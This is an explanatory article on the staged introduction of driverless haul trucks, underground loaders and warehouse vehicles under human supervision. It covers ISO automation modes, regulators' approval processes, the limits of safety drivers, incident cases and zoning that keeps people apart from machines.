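# Staged deployment of driverless industrial vehicles under human supervision

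## What are driverless industrial vehicles, and how do they find their way?

A driverless industrial vehicle is a mobile work machine that carries out its normal operating cycle on a closed site with nobody at the controls. The most familiar example is the haul truck in a surface mine, which takes ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump and returns empty for the next load. Warehouses, container terminals, freight yards and farms also run driverless machines. People at all of these sites still survey the routes, assign the work, watch the machines from a control room, repair them, and often drive other vehicles on the same roads.

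Mining companies have both commercial and safety reasons for removing the driver. The commercial reasons include lower labour costs, longer operating hours and more efficient assignment of trucks (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020, *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining*). On safety, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), includes one underground mine's account of a rockfall that buried and destroyed a drill while it was working by itself, and would probably have killed a driver on board.

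### The machines

Surface haul trucks and underground loaders were the most common types among the 183 automated mining fleets that Haight and Burgess-Limerick report for 2022. The loader, which miners call a load-haul-dump machine or LHD, scoops up blasted rock, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out. Usually, a person in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to autonomous mode to carry the rock, dump it and return. More than 50 mines have installed loaders of this kind since 2006. Filling the bucket is harder to automate than the other steps, but manufacturers now offer that too.

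Driverless dozers push away the rock above a coal seam. They work at only a few sites, and at one Queensland mine a single person supervises up to four of them. Blast-hole drills bore the pattern of holes for explosives, moving slowly from one hole to the next. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 426 automated drills in June 2026. Automation is also extending to light vehicles and to water trucks, which wet the roads to keep dust down.

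Excavators are the main exception. In 2023, Haight and Burgess-Limerick foresaw no driverless excavators, only functions that assist the person in the cab. A driverless truck therefore usually works beside a manned machine while being loaded.

Outside mining, the machines are smaller and work in different surroundings. Warehouse trucks lift and carry pallets indoors, often in aisles where people walk. Terminal tractors pull container trailers between the quay and the storage stacks of a port, and yard tractors move trailers between parking bays and loading docks. Farm tractors work a field in parallel passes. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) acknowledges the Western Australian mining code as a source.

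### What a closed site provides

The operator of a closed site decides who comes in, where the roads run and how fast vehicles may travel. No single person can stop the traffic on a public road, which is open to strangers whose destinations are unknown. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) recommends controls that build on the site operator's powers, including stopping work in bad weather, changing routes, lowering speeds, and training everyone on the site in the hazards of driverless machines, even people who never go near one.

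The operator can also halt the whole driverless fleet, whereas no highway authority could stop all its traffic within minutes. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a pit ramp and one of its tyres exploded. Site staff stopped every driverless truck, cleared people from the area and set up a 400-metre exclusion zone, according to the regulator's summary that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce.

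Even on closed sites, people enter the autonomous operating zone, the designated area in which machines may run in autonomous mode. NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) lists inspections, repairs, road maintenance and shift changes as reasons. Sites use access rules and barriers to separate people from the autonomous machines, but the separation is rarely complete.

Not every closed site suits the machines. One underground mine abandoned semi-autonomous loaders because its levels branched off a spiral ramp with tight turns. Drivers would force a loader around the turns, sometimes scraping the wall, but the automated loaders needed a safety margin on each side and stopped whenever they came too close to the rock.

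### One haul cycle, step by step

Driverless trucks follow a map. To make it, surveyors record the roads, loading areas and dumps, and staff enter lanes, intersections and turning loops in the control system. A truck can only go where the map provides a route, so mapping errors lead to driving errors. The map may be wrong because the road has worn or shifted since the survey, or because somebody loaded an old version onto the truck. Collisions can also happen when the map is correct but the routes on it aren't marked on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes an intersection and turning loop that were in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A driverless truck turned there on night shift and collided with a manned water cart.

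The truck calculates its position from satellite signals, as a car's navigation system does. An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, tracks its movement between satellite fixes. Satellite signals do not reach underground tunnels and are unreliable inside warehouses, so machines there need another reference. Underground loaders carry laser scanners that measure the distance to the walls.

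The control system assigns the truck to an excavator and a dump. The excavator operator marks where the truck should stop for loading, and the system plans a route to that spot.

Hamada and Saito describe how Hitachi Construction Machinery's haulage system keeps trucks apart using a technique taken from the railways. The control system divides the route into sections and grants each section to one truck at a time. As a truck nears the end of its granted stretch, it requests the next section, and it stops if no permission arrives. For example, if trucks A and B are approaching a merge and A already holds the merging section, B waits. The stretch reserved for a truck is called its permission line. Drivers of manned vehicles can see these lines on a cab screen that is part of the site-awareness system.

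Requiring permission to move keeps a truck away from vehicles whose position the control system knows, but not from a fallen rock or a person without a radio. The truck detects these with its own sensors, typically millimetre-wave radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The sensors can fail because of dirt, poor light, uneven ground or vibration, and they can miss objects that are very small, very dark or moving very fast.

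The vehicles and the control system exchange positions, tasks, permissions and stop commands by radio, and reception is poor in a deep pit. In the Hitachi design, a truck can keep driving inside its granted section without contacting the control system, so a short gap in coverage need not stop it. This also lets the control system handle more trucks over the same network.

Supervisors in a control room watch the fleet on screens, deal with stopped trucks, and answer radio calls from people in the pit. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a control-room worker from an earlier study who put the average at 25 trucks per person. Meanwhile, the truck reaches the crusher or dump, tips its load, receives a new task and starts back.

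### Remote control, semi-autonomous and autonomous

People use "autonomous" loosely. The Western Australian code applies the word to semi-autonomous machines as well, and some market counts include machines that a person drives from a distance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draws finer lines. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the standard numbered ISO 17757, distinguishes the following:

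- **Manual mode:** a person controls the machine and is responsible for watching its surroundings. The machine may still have automated features, such as traction control or automatic digging.
- **Remote control:** a person controls the machine from a device that is not on the machine. The cab is empty, but somebody is driving.
- **Semi-autonomous machine:** the machine runs in autonomous mode for part of its cycle and needs active control by a person for some of its tasks. The underground loader described above is an example.
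- **Autonomous machine:** the machine runs in autonomous mode throughout its normal cycle. Most driverless haul trucks belong here.

In autonomous mode, the machine performs "all machine safety-critical and earth-moving or mining functions" of its defined operation, including braking and steering, without a person's involvement. A person may still give it a destination, and a truck that receives every assignment from a control room counts as autonomous.

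The current edition of the standard is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving machines and mobile mining machines, on the surface and underground, and the networks and control systems they depend on. Many of its provisions can apply to other worksite machines. A separate standard, ISO 15817, covers remote control. The French text, ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), keeps the 2017 definitions of the modes. Its list of changes includes braking and steering tests adapted to autonomous operation, requirements on electromagnetic interference, more material on cybersecurity, and a sample form for demonstrating compliance. The counterpart for farm machinery, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), adds a "partially automated" category.

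### Written rules and trained software

The ISO modes do not specify how the software is built. A truck that follows a rule written by an engineer and a truck steered by a neural network can both be autonomous machines. The difference matters a good deal for safety, so it helps to distinguish three ways of building the software.

In programmed path-following, engineers write the driving rule by hand. In the simplest version, the software measures how far the truck is from the planned line and how far its heading is from the line's direction, then steers to reduce both errors. The map sets the speed. An engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do for a given input.

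Learned perception uses software trained on examples to recognise what the sensors pick up, for instance to tell a light vehicle from a cloud of dust. The software outputs a label and a location, and a written rule can still determine whether the vehicle brakes. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, ISO 17757 already allows for this kind of software and acknowledges that a classifier's accuracy depends partly on how well it was trained.

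A learned controller is trained software that itself sets the steering, the speed or the movement of a bucket or blade, using a rule learned from recorded examples or by trial and error.

Trucks in established mining fleets mainly follow programmed paths. Hitachi's trucks use satellite and inertial measurements to follow a planned route, and Western Australian incident summaries describe trucks that braked after leaving a "programmed path". Suppliers publish little about their software, so this conclusion rests on how the systems behave and how their makers describe them, and particular products may still include trained components. Newer suppliers advertise all-round perception and optimised dispatching, but a vehicle with both could still steer by a hand-written rule.

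By 1992 a driverless truck with an 85-ton payload was in production use at the Torigatayama limestone quarry in Japan. A person could drive it along a course by radio control, and its computer would "learn" the course and repeat it. The word "learn" can mislead, because the computer only recorded the route, and engineers had written the rule for following it.

Most operating experience with driverless haul trucks comes from trucks that follow driving rules written by people. It provides a lot of evidence about maps, radios, roads and the people nearby, but much less about controllers that use machine learning. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a warning by the engineer Cummings that systems using machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and need new engineering processes.

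### From the first commercial fleets to 2026

Torigatayama was an early exception; commercial haulage systems for surface mines arrived in 2008, in Chile and Australia. Underground, the Finsch diamond mine in South Africa had automated trucks and semi-autonomous loaders by 2006, and an access control system kept people out of the production area. In 2014, an Australian surface mine completed the first fully automated production drilling of a bench.

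Suppliers announce their own milestones, so these figures are company claims. In April 2026, Komatsu announced its 1,000th "ultra-class" driverless truck, a machine with a 290-tonne payload at Nevada Gold Mines, according to Canadian Mining Journal. Epiroc and Hancock Iron Ore say they have converted 78 trucks of different makes from manual to driverless operation at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia. They also say the fleet took more than three years to move its first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the latest 100 million, The Construction Index reports.

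The Chinese company EACON claims the largest number. EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) reports more than 2,500 trucks "automated" across 30 projects, but it is unclear from that word how many of them run without a driver today. The same release announces that six converted trucks at a gold mine are working day shifts without safety drivers (people who ride along during trials, ready to take over).

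GlobalData, a market research company, is the best source for an independent count. Its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide total at 5,684 autonomous and "autonomous-ready" haul trucks on surface mines in July 2026. The number running without a driver is therefore lower, but the headline figure does not show by how much. The earlier figures below come from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) and from Mining Technology, a trade publication that uses the same counts. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

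| Date | Worldwide | China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

In 2025 Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 driverless trucks by the end of 2030, but the count passed that figure within a year. Almost all of the recent growth was in China, which added 1,753 trucks in the year to July 2026, while the rest of the world added 99. The Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG now rank ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar, which led the market two years earlier.

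Counts from different years may not be comparable. S&P Global (2023) cited a GlobalData figure of 975 trucks in Australia in May 2023, but GlobalData's figure for July 2024 was 927. A change in what the company counted seems more likely than a shrinking fleet. Driverless trucks remain a minority of all haul trucks. McNinch, in slides from NIOSH's mining research division, put them at about 3.5% of active haul trucks when there were just over 2,000 driverless trucks. If the world's total haul truck fleet has stayed the same size and both counts cover the same kinds of truck, the share is now near 10%.

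The public safety record comes from Australia, but most of the trucks are elsewhere. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data internationally and could obtain detailed descriptions only from Australia. GlobalData counted 1,024 of the trucks there in July 2025, about 27% of its total, and Australia's share has probably fallen since.

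## How is a driverless fleet introduced, stage by stage?

Mines usually introduce driverless machines in steps, starting with a few machines in a small area and adding hours, machines and roads as results allow. In its code for Western Australia, the Department of Mines and Petroleum advises companies to "start simple and small and gradually build up capacity", and not to treat automation as a "plug and play" product.

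The sequence in the table comes partly from the Western Australian code and the New South Wales guideline, neither of which sets a fixed list of stages, and partly from projects that companies have described in public. Much of the last two columns is inference, because neither document contains pass marks or a rule for moving a fleet back a stage. Some sites merge stages or take them in a different order.

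| Stage | What the site examines or tests | What opens the next stage | What should send the project back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability study | Layout, ore body, radio coverage, workforce, cost | A business case with a realistic timetable | Roads or tunnels the machines cannot negotiate |
| Site risk assessment | Every foreseeable way a person could meet a machine | A working control for each serious hazard | A hazard missing from the assessment |
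| Regulator's approval, where the law requires it | The project plan and the supplier's evidence | Approval, with any conditions | A change that the plan does not cover |
| Tests in an isolated area | Steering, braking, detection, stop commands, loss of radio | Recorded passes for the software version going into service, and a decision on every open defect | A failed safety test or a new software version |
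| Running with a safety driver | The same functions on working roads | An explanation for every intervention, and stop functions that work without the driver | An unexplained intervention or an accidental change of mode |
| Driverless running in limited hours | The whole operation, including the people around the trucks | Crews who can handle faults, and no unresolved failure to stop | Uncommanded movement, a failure to stop, or a truck outside its zone |
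| Night shift | What drivers of manned vehicles can see, and night staffing | Results as good as those by day | Near misses linked to darkness or glare |
| More trucks and more of the site | Radio load, supervisors' workload, new roads and junctions | A fresh risk assessment for each extension | Faults or workload that outgrow the controls |

### Suitability and site risk

The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects a company to write a business case for automation. This should cover the expected benefits, the limits of the technology, the hazards automation would add to an existing operation, and a realistic lead time that includes trials. Mines that move large volumes without interruption have the most to gain, while mines with geologically complex ore bodies are harder to automate. The department also recommends assessing the risks of the whole mine before the company commits itself,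 while designers can still remove a hazard instead of writing a procedure for it.

The *Guideline for the Implementation of Autonomous Systems in Mining* (2019) comes from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, a network of mining companies, manufacturers and researchers. It borrows parts of the Western Australian code and covers a wider range of projects, from a single vehicle to a highly autonomous fleet. It includes advice for slow, phased and fast introduction, according to Mining Zimbabwe's *Top miners back autonomous systems guidelines*. Chirag Sathe of the mining company BHP, who co-led the guideline project, said automation "hasn't been a smooth ride" for companies that had already adopted it.

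The workforce needs as much preparation as the roads. Before one Chilean mine changed to driverless haulage, managers interviewed more than 200 employees and assessed their trust in autonomous systems and willingness to retrain. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the managers moved 80 of them into the new jobs. The mine then trained these 80 on simulators and issued certificates based on the hours they completed.

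Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, had tried various forms of remote and automated loading since 1998 and began installing its current system in 2010. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) describes how representatives of everyone affected spent three days working through the consequences for each job in the mine. They found that every underground task would change. For instance, crews could no longer pass through sections where the loaders were running, but shift handovers could take longer because the loaders kept working.

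This was the mine's third attempt, and it succeeded. Daily output rose by 23%. The case study does not explain why the earlier attempts failed, so it is hard to know how much the three days of preparation contributed. One of its four authors was also the mine's automation project manager.

Other mines gave up on automation. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that underground mines often lose production while they bring in automated loaders, and that projects need firm support from senior management to get through this period. This loss could also tempt managers to move to the next stage too early.

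The NSW Resources Regulator lists 15 subjects for the risk assessment, including ways into and out of the autonomous operating zone, road rules, mode selection, approaching a machine for repair, cybersecurity and changes in the weather. The regulator tells mines to assume that an unintended encounter between a machine and one person could kill that person. It does not accept any increase in risk to workers, whatever the reason for introducing the machines. Similarly, under the Western Australian code, the controls should make the operation at least as safe as a manned one could reasonably be, even when the system loses communication.

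This assessment needs both the supplier's knowledge of the software and the mine's knowledge of its roads. Under the Western Australian code, the supplier should tell the mine about residual risks, the hazards that the design has not removed. The mine should then address them in its own safety plan. Haight and Burgess-Limerick criticise the code for omitting human behaviour from its list of what risk assessors need to understand. They regard this as a serious gap, since many of the remaining hazards involve people reading a display, crossing a boundary or changing a mode.

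### What a regulator approves

As written in 2015, under the state's 1994 mine safety law, the Western Australian code requires a company to submit a project management plan for a new mine. A company bringing driverless machines into an existing mine should submit an addendum to its plan, because the Department of Mines and Petroleum regards this as a substantial change. The plan describes:

- the system, its limitations and how it fails to a safe state;
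- the autonomous and non-autonomous areas, and the tasks people will do inside the autonomous ones;
- commissioning, maintenance and inspection;
- how the mine will manage later changes;
- training, including a "ramp-up plan";
- how the mine will investigate failures.

Its appendices include the detailed risk assessment, an emergency response plan and the test protocols.

The Government of British Columbia (2024) requires companies to submit a similar plan to the Chief Inspector of Mines before using "emerging technology" at a new or existing mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that a company applying to run driverless trucks in Alberta must supply brake and steering test results and a letter from the manufacturer stating that the system complies with ISO 17757. A director may attach legally binding conditions to an approval (Government of Alberta, 2021). Since 31 March 2023, Alberta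 employers have also had to meet ISO standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving machinery (Government of Alberta, *Change highlights*, 2023).

A regulator may approve far more automation than a company has tried out. At the Kearl oil sands mine in Alberta, the regulator cleared Imperial Oil to automate its entire fleet while a pilot was still under way. According to International Mining, Imperial planned to have roughly 20 trucks in the pilot during 2020 before deciding whether to automate the rest. The approval therefore left Imperial largely free to decide how fast to expand.

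A plan can show that a company has identified the hazards and assigned people to control them, but not that the trucks will stop in time on that mine's roads. Alberta requires brake and steering results, which provide some of that evidence. The site still has to test the complete system.

### Testing on separate ground

To run driverless, a truck built for a driver first needs a drive-by-wire system, which lets electronic commands operate the steering, brakes and engine. EACON Mining Technology converted six Komatsu HD1500 trucks from a Western Australian gold mine this way. The company reports that it first designed and validated the system, integrated it with the rest of the equipment, and tested individual autonomous features and safety at the Mulgarrie operation. The trucks started driverless work in the active Havana Pit only after these steps.

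Testing in this order makes faults easier to trace. Suppose a truck stops too late. If engineers have already measured how quickly the brakes respond to an electronic command, they can look for the cause in the sensors, the software or the radio link.

The Western Australian code recommends a segregated or isolated area for commissioning, which is the work of testing a system and handing it over to the site. The test plan should contain safety, performance and integration tests. Safety tests check, for example, that a truck stops when a supervisor sends a stop command or when the radio link fails. Performance tests check that the truck can do its job, such as staying in its lane with a full load. Integration tests check that the trucks, control system and manned vehicles exchange correct information.

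The site should record each pass, failure and defect, along with the version of the system tested, because a truck that stopped correctly before a software update may behave differently after it. The code calls for a formal process to deal with unresolved defects, but does not require a system to be free of known defects. Somebody has to decide which defects the site can accept, and on what terms.

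Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the code's advice on acceptance testing does not mention the system's future users. Experience at Northparkes supports their criticism. Control-room operators there had to acknowledge each of the fault alarms that made sense to commissioning engineers but had no use in daily work. At least once, an operator who had grown used to these alarms failed to react to a critical error. The mine later reduced the number of alarms. Engineers testing the loaders by themselves could easily have missed the problem, because the alarms were useful to them.

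Separate ground also lacks much of what makes a mine difficult. It has little other traffic, no production target and perhaps no heavily watered ramp. Good results there justify little more than trying the trucks on working roads under close control.

### Why a safety driver is a weak safeguard

Many projects put a safety driver in the cab for this step. The driver may not always be alert, or act as a safeguard independent of the automated system.

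In June 2014, a "check driver" at a mine in Western Australia was in the cab of an autonomous truck, calibrating it on a haul road. The driver appears to have switched the truck to manual mode by accident. Fifteen seconds later, the truck mounted a windrow, the bank of earth along the edge of the road. Nobody was hurt, but the mine suspended its autonomous fleet.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick classify this as a mode error, a mistake about whether the person or the machine is in control. Control had passed from the truck to the person on board, who apparently did not know. At an illustrative 40 km/h, a truck covers about 170 metres in 15 seconds. Having a driver on board did not prevent this accident, which would not have happened if nobody had been at the mode switch.

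This is a single case with a brief published summary, but there are also general reasons to expect little from a safety driver. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that people are bad at tasks that require constant vigilance. Someone who watches a machine for hours without having to act may lose track of what it is doing and respond late when it fails. Driving skills can also fade. In February 2018, a worker inspecting and calibrating an autonomous truck drove it a short distance manually and parked it. The truck then rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that lost driving skill may have caused this, though the record does not establish it.

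The safety driver also faces the danger that automation is meant to remove. The Western Australian code lists having passengers, observers or technicians aboard an operating autonomous vehicle as a potential risk. In May 2018 a driverless truck in the state slid on a wet ramp, turned sideways and rolled onto its cab side. A safety driver on board during a trial could have been badly hurt in such an accident.

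A trial with a safety driver can end without an accident even if the truck could not have managed alone, because the driver may brake before dangerous situations develop. To judge whether the driver can be removed, the site should therefore record each intervention and use the truck's data to work out what would have happened without it. The site should also test the stop functions separately, with no help from anyone on board.

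ISO 17757 now addresses the fault that the 2014 incident exposed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say the standard requires a way to prevent unsafe mode changes, including unintentional ones caused by a single human error. It also requires that people be able to engage autonomous mode from a safe position. A site that still uses safety drivers can check both requirements before a trial begins.

Safety drivers can still be useful, because a person with a working brake may well prevent a collision at low speed on a quiet road. But much of the protection comes from the low speed and the quiet road, and a site loses that protection if it raises the speed or adds traffic because a driver is on board.

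### The first shifts without a driver

In July 2026, EACON Mining Technology's trucks at the Havana Pit were working only day shifts. Night shifts are to follow, and the company says the day-shift work is preparing the site team for them. It will continue to evaluate the fleet's operation and safety. In its announcement, the company gives no results from the earlier tests and does not say what the trucks or the team must achieve before night work begins, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding each test was.

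Limited hours make it easier to have specialists on site when something goes wrong. They also postpone the hazards of darkness, which affect people more than the truck's radar and lidar. In June 2019 a water cart in Western Australia entered an intersection at night in front of an autonomous truck and stopped three metres from it. A light tower was shining towards the cart's windscreen, and the driver had misread the truck's position on the mapping display. A site could run by day for months without anyone discovering this problem. Before starting night work, it makes sense to drive the routes in manned vehicles after dark, check the lighting at each junction, and test whether drivers read their screens correctly.

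Some events should stop the fleet at any stage. The Western Australian code lists occurrences that mines must report, including a machine that leaves its designated area because of a malfunction, moves before the "all clear", or fails to stop on command. Mines may also have to report unexpected switching between autonomous and manual mode, or an abnormal response during testing. In New South Wales, mine operators must review their safety controls when one fails, when they identify a new hazard, and after any incident they must report to the NSW Resources Regulator.

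After an incident, sites often suspend the machines before they investigate. When an autonomous drill hit a parked light vehicle in October 2018, the mine stopped its other autonomous machines and tested their hazard detection systems. For less serious events, the Western Australian code suggests restricted operating modes. A site might return to running only in daylight or at lower speeds while it looks for the cause, in effect going back a stage without shutting down the project.

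The code sets no minimum number of hours for any stage. A long run without an accident is weaker evidence of safety if serious accidents are rare to begin with.

### More trucks, more roads

Operators can become careless when they expand a successful project. The NSW Resources Regulator warns of a "temptation to expand the scope" of driverless machines without proper risk management. It says expanding this way can weaken or remove existing controls and keep mine operators from noticing that they need new ones.

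This is partly because the number of pairs of trucks that could meet grows faster than the fleet. A fleet of *n* trucks has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six trucks make 15 pairs and 26 trucks make 325. That is almost 22 times as many pairs in a fleet a little over four times as large. Many of those pairs will never share a road, so the risk doesn't simply rise in proportion to their number. Still, more trucks will need the same stretches of road, the same radio network and, when they stop, the same supervisors. Tests on six trucks cannot show how the system handles all of this at once.

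The Centinela copper mine in Chile planned this kind of increase. Diario El Zonda reports that its Encuentro Sulfuros pit started with six autonomous trucks in February 2026 and aimed for 26 by the end of the year. The company already had some experience from its Esperanza Sur pit, which began operating in 2023 as part of the same autonomous strategy. It expects the two pits together to have more than 100 autonomous machines by 2027. On 12 November 2026, an autonomous truck at the mine went over a drop after a communication failure, but early reports did not establish whether the failure caused the accident or whether the expansion contributed to it.

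Roy Hill grew more slowly at first. The companies report that the first 100 million tonnes took three years or more and the latest 100 million took five months, so average monthly tonnage rose at least sevenfold. This fits the advice to start small, but The Construction Index reports no accident or intervention rates alongside the tonnage, so the figures do not show whether safety kept pace.

A smaller expansion can be easier to judge. At the Queensland coal mine with driverless dozers, each supervisor began with two machines and gradually worked up to four. Northparkes crews also tried giving one operator four loaders. One person could do it but became too tired, so the crews settled on three.

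In their first project, at Garpenberg in Sweden, Volvo Autonomous Solutions and the mining company Boliden gave driverless trucks a single task, carrying rock from an on-site quarry to strengthen and raise a dam. Today's Trucking's *Volvo, Boliden move 700,000 tonnes autonomously at Swedish mine* gives a total of more than 11,000 trips and 56,000 kilometres, or about five kilometres per trip. The companies describe the project as a first step towards further work together. Because the trucks repeat one route, staff can inspect all of it and learn its weak points, but success there is only weak evidence that the trucks could handle a pit whose roads change every week.

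In such a pit, the working area keeps expanding or changing even if the number of trucks stays the same. Someone has to enter each new road or boundary in the control system, check it on the ground and explain it to the people nearby. A failure in this process caused the 2014 collision at the unmarked turning loop. The regulator found that the mine's change management for planning and assigning roads in the control system was inadequate. In May 2018, staff made a similar error when they updated the boundary for an autonomous drill. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working and stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill, after workers had alerted the control room.

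Software updates need the same care. Mines told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that they spend considerable effort testing updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers give them limited information about what has changed. The Western Australian code calls for approval before a change, acceptance tests after it, and a log of all changes to the control system. In effect, the trucks return to the test area for a while after each significant update, even if they have run without drivers for years.

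Training has to expand as well. One new Australian coal mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that its greatest challenge was teaching everyone on site to work safely around the trucks. BHP says it has trained more than 4,800 workers at Escondida, a copper mine in Chile. In July 2025, it announced the end of a five-year programme that introduced 33 autonomous trucks and eight drills in the mine's Escondida Norte section.

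The following month, the mine's union publicised two accidents (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, Reuters). One truck collided with a shovel on 25 August, and another overturned. The union said the second truck overturned a week before the collision, while BHP said one of the two accidents happened in March. Neither side reported any injuries. The union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, and BHP has an interest in defending the programme.

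BHP and the union also disagreed about the risk to workers. BHP said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material moves through the pit. Patricio Tapia, the head of the union, said workers still do other tasks in the area, including road maintenance.

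## How do zones keep people and driverless vehicles apart?

People still do some work near driverless trucks. The Escondida union gives the example of road maintenance, which has to take place on the roads the trucks use. Sites keep people safe in three main ways. Most underground loader areas use full exclusion, meaning nobody enters while the machines are running. Surface mines usually use managed mixing, in which manned vehicles share the roads with driverless trucks but carry equipment that reports their position. In warehouses, people and machines often share the same floor, and the machines have to detect people and stop.

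All three designs need boundaries both in the software and on the ground, because the machines follow the software while people rely on the fences, earth banks, cones and signs they can see. If the two sets of boundaries differ, a machine can enter an area where people reasonably think they are safe.

### Shutting people out

Full exclusion suits an underground loader area because it usually has only a few entrances. The mine puts a barrier across each entrance, such as a gate with a switch or a light beam that detects anything passing through, and connects it to the control system. Before the loaders start, someone checks that the area is empty and resets the barriers. If a person then opens a gate or breaks a beam, the loaders stop. A loader that strays out of the area also breaks the beam and stops.

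The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't rely on the loader recognising a person or the person reading a screen. But a barrier detects people only as they cross it, so it doesn't protect someone who is already inside when a colleague resets it. Checking that the zone is empty before start-up therefore matters as much as the barrier.

The main disadvantage is lost access. One person walking through a beam can stop every loader in the area, and crews lose routes they used to take, as they did at Northparkes. A mine can reduce this problem by dividing the area into smaller zones, so a crew can work in one while the loaders run in another. But each division adds a barrier to maintain and a boundary to keep up to date in the control system.

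Letting manned vehicles into an automated zone is difficult underground. *Evaluation of Coordination Strategies for Underground Automated Vehicle Fleets in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a typical layout in which a single main tunnel gives access to the rest of the mine, there are few places to pass, and the automated machines' fixed routes overlap. A driver who meets a loader in a narrow tunnel may have no way round it. Manned vehicles also make the traffic harder to coordinate because their drivers are less predictable than the automated machines.

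Automated container terminals commonly fence off the area where driverless vehicles carry containers, and people enter only after staff have stopped the vehicles there.

### Sharing a warehouse floor

People and driverless trucks can share a warehouse floor because the trucks are small and slow. A loaded haul truck weighing 500 tonnes and travelling at 40 km/h has more than 10,000 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne warehouse truck at a brisk walking pace.

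*Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023) divides the areas where driverless warehouse trucks run into several types of zone. Its term "operating zone" has a narrower meaning than a mine's "autonomous operating zone" because the standard applies different rules to different parts of the same building.

| Zone | What it is | How it protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | The defined area in which a truck operates, set out by floor markings, signs, fences or the navigation system | The truck detects people in its path and stops |
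| Operating hazard zone | A part of the operating zone where a person can be exposed to a hazard, such as a loading point or a place with little clearance | Low speed, markings and warnings make up for reduced detection or space |
| Restricted zone | An enclosed space intended to keep out unauthorised people | Only people with permission and training in the specific hazards may enter |
| Confined zone | An enclosed space intended to keep everyone out | The enclosure separates people from the trucks |

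A truck's speed limit depends on its clearance (the gap between it and the nearest fixed structure) and on whether its person detection is active. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a guide by a testing and certification company, gives an example in which the truck has more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead. With person detection active, the truck may travel at its rated speed, the top speed its manufacturer specifies, and the area counts as an operating zone. With detection muted, the limit falls to 0.3 metres per second, about a fifth of walking pace, and the area becomes an operating hazard zone, which needs floor markings or extra warnings.

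A truck may need to mute its detection when it picks up a load, because its sensors would otherwise treat the rack or conveyor as an obstacle. A person needs roughly half a metre to stand beside the truck without being crushed against a wall, so smaller gaps require stricter measures. Annex A of the standard lists all the combinations. ISO updated the standard in 2023, so a company planning a warehouse should check the current table rather than the 2020 edition.

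Where a truck does rely on detection, the standard requires both the parts of the control system that detect people and those that apply the brakes to reach performance level d, the second highest of five. At this level, the probability of a dangerous failure is less than one in a million per hour.

The standard requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person in its path, but according to TÜV Rheinland, it does not cover people who walk up to a truck or step sideways into its path. A fully compliant truck may therefore do little to protect someone who comes round the end of a rack just as it arrives. The layout has to deal with this danger, for instance by keeping walkways away from blind corners or slowing trucks near those corners.

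The standard also excludes trucks intended for public zones, which are open to people with no training, instruction or awareness of the trucks. A warehouse that lets visiting lorry drivers walk freely across the floor comes close to creating a public zone, even if the building plan labels the area differently.

### Mixing traffic in a surface mine

Surface mines cannot exclude everyone from the haul roads because too many jobs, from loading trucks to maintaining roads, need people. In North American Mining's *Issues in collision avoidance* (2025), an expert from Wabtec, a supplier to the industry, says that no mine is entirely automated and that none is likely to be soon. Wabtec has a commercial interest, but the range of work people do at existing mines supports the point.

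Western Australia's current code on mine traffic is the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). It classifies roads and other areas where mobile machines operate as a principal mining hazard, meaning one that could reasonably cause several deaths. Mine operators must have a plan to manage this hazard, with controls that eliminate or reduce encounters between different types of vehicle and between vehicles and pedestrians. In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators may use another method if it is at least as safe, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what they could reasonably have done.

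The new code refers readers to the 2015 code for the details of automation. Under the new code, companies have to show the regulator that they can manage the change to autonomous mining through a "high-risk mining activity notification" instead of the project management plan that the 2015 code called for.

The most reliable way to prevent encounters between vehicles is to put them on separate roads. Both codes recommend separate roads for light vehicles where practicable, but the 2026 code warns that a new road should not increase risk by adding intersections between light and heavy traffic. A separate road that crosses the haul road several times may be no safer than a short shared stretch.

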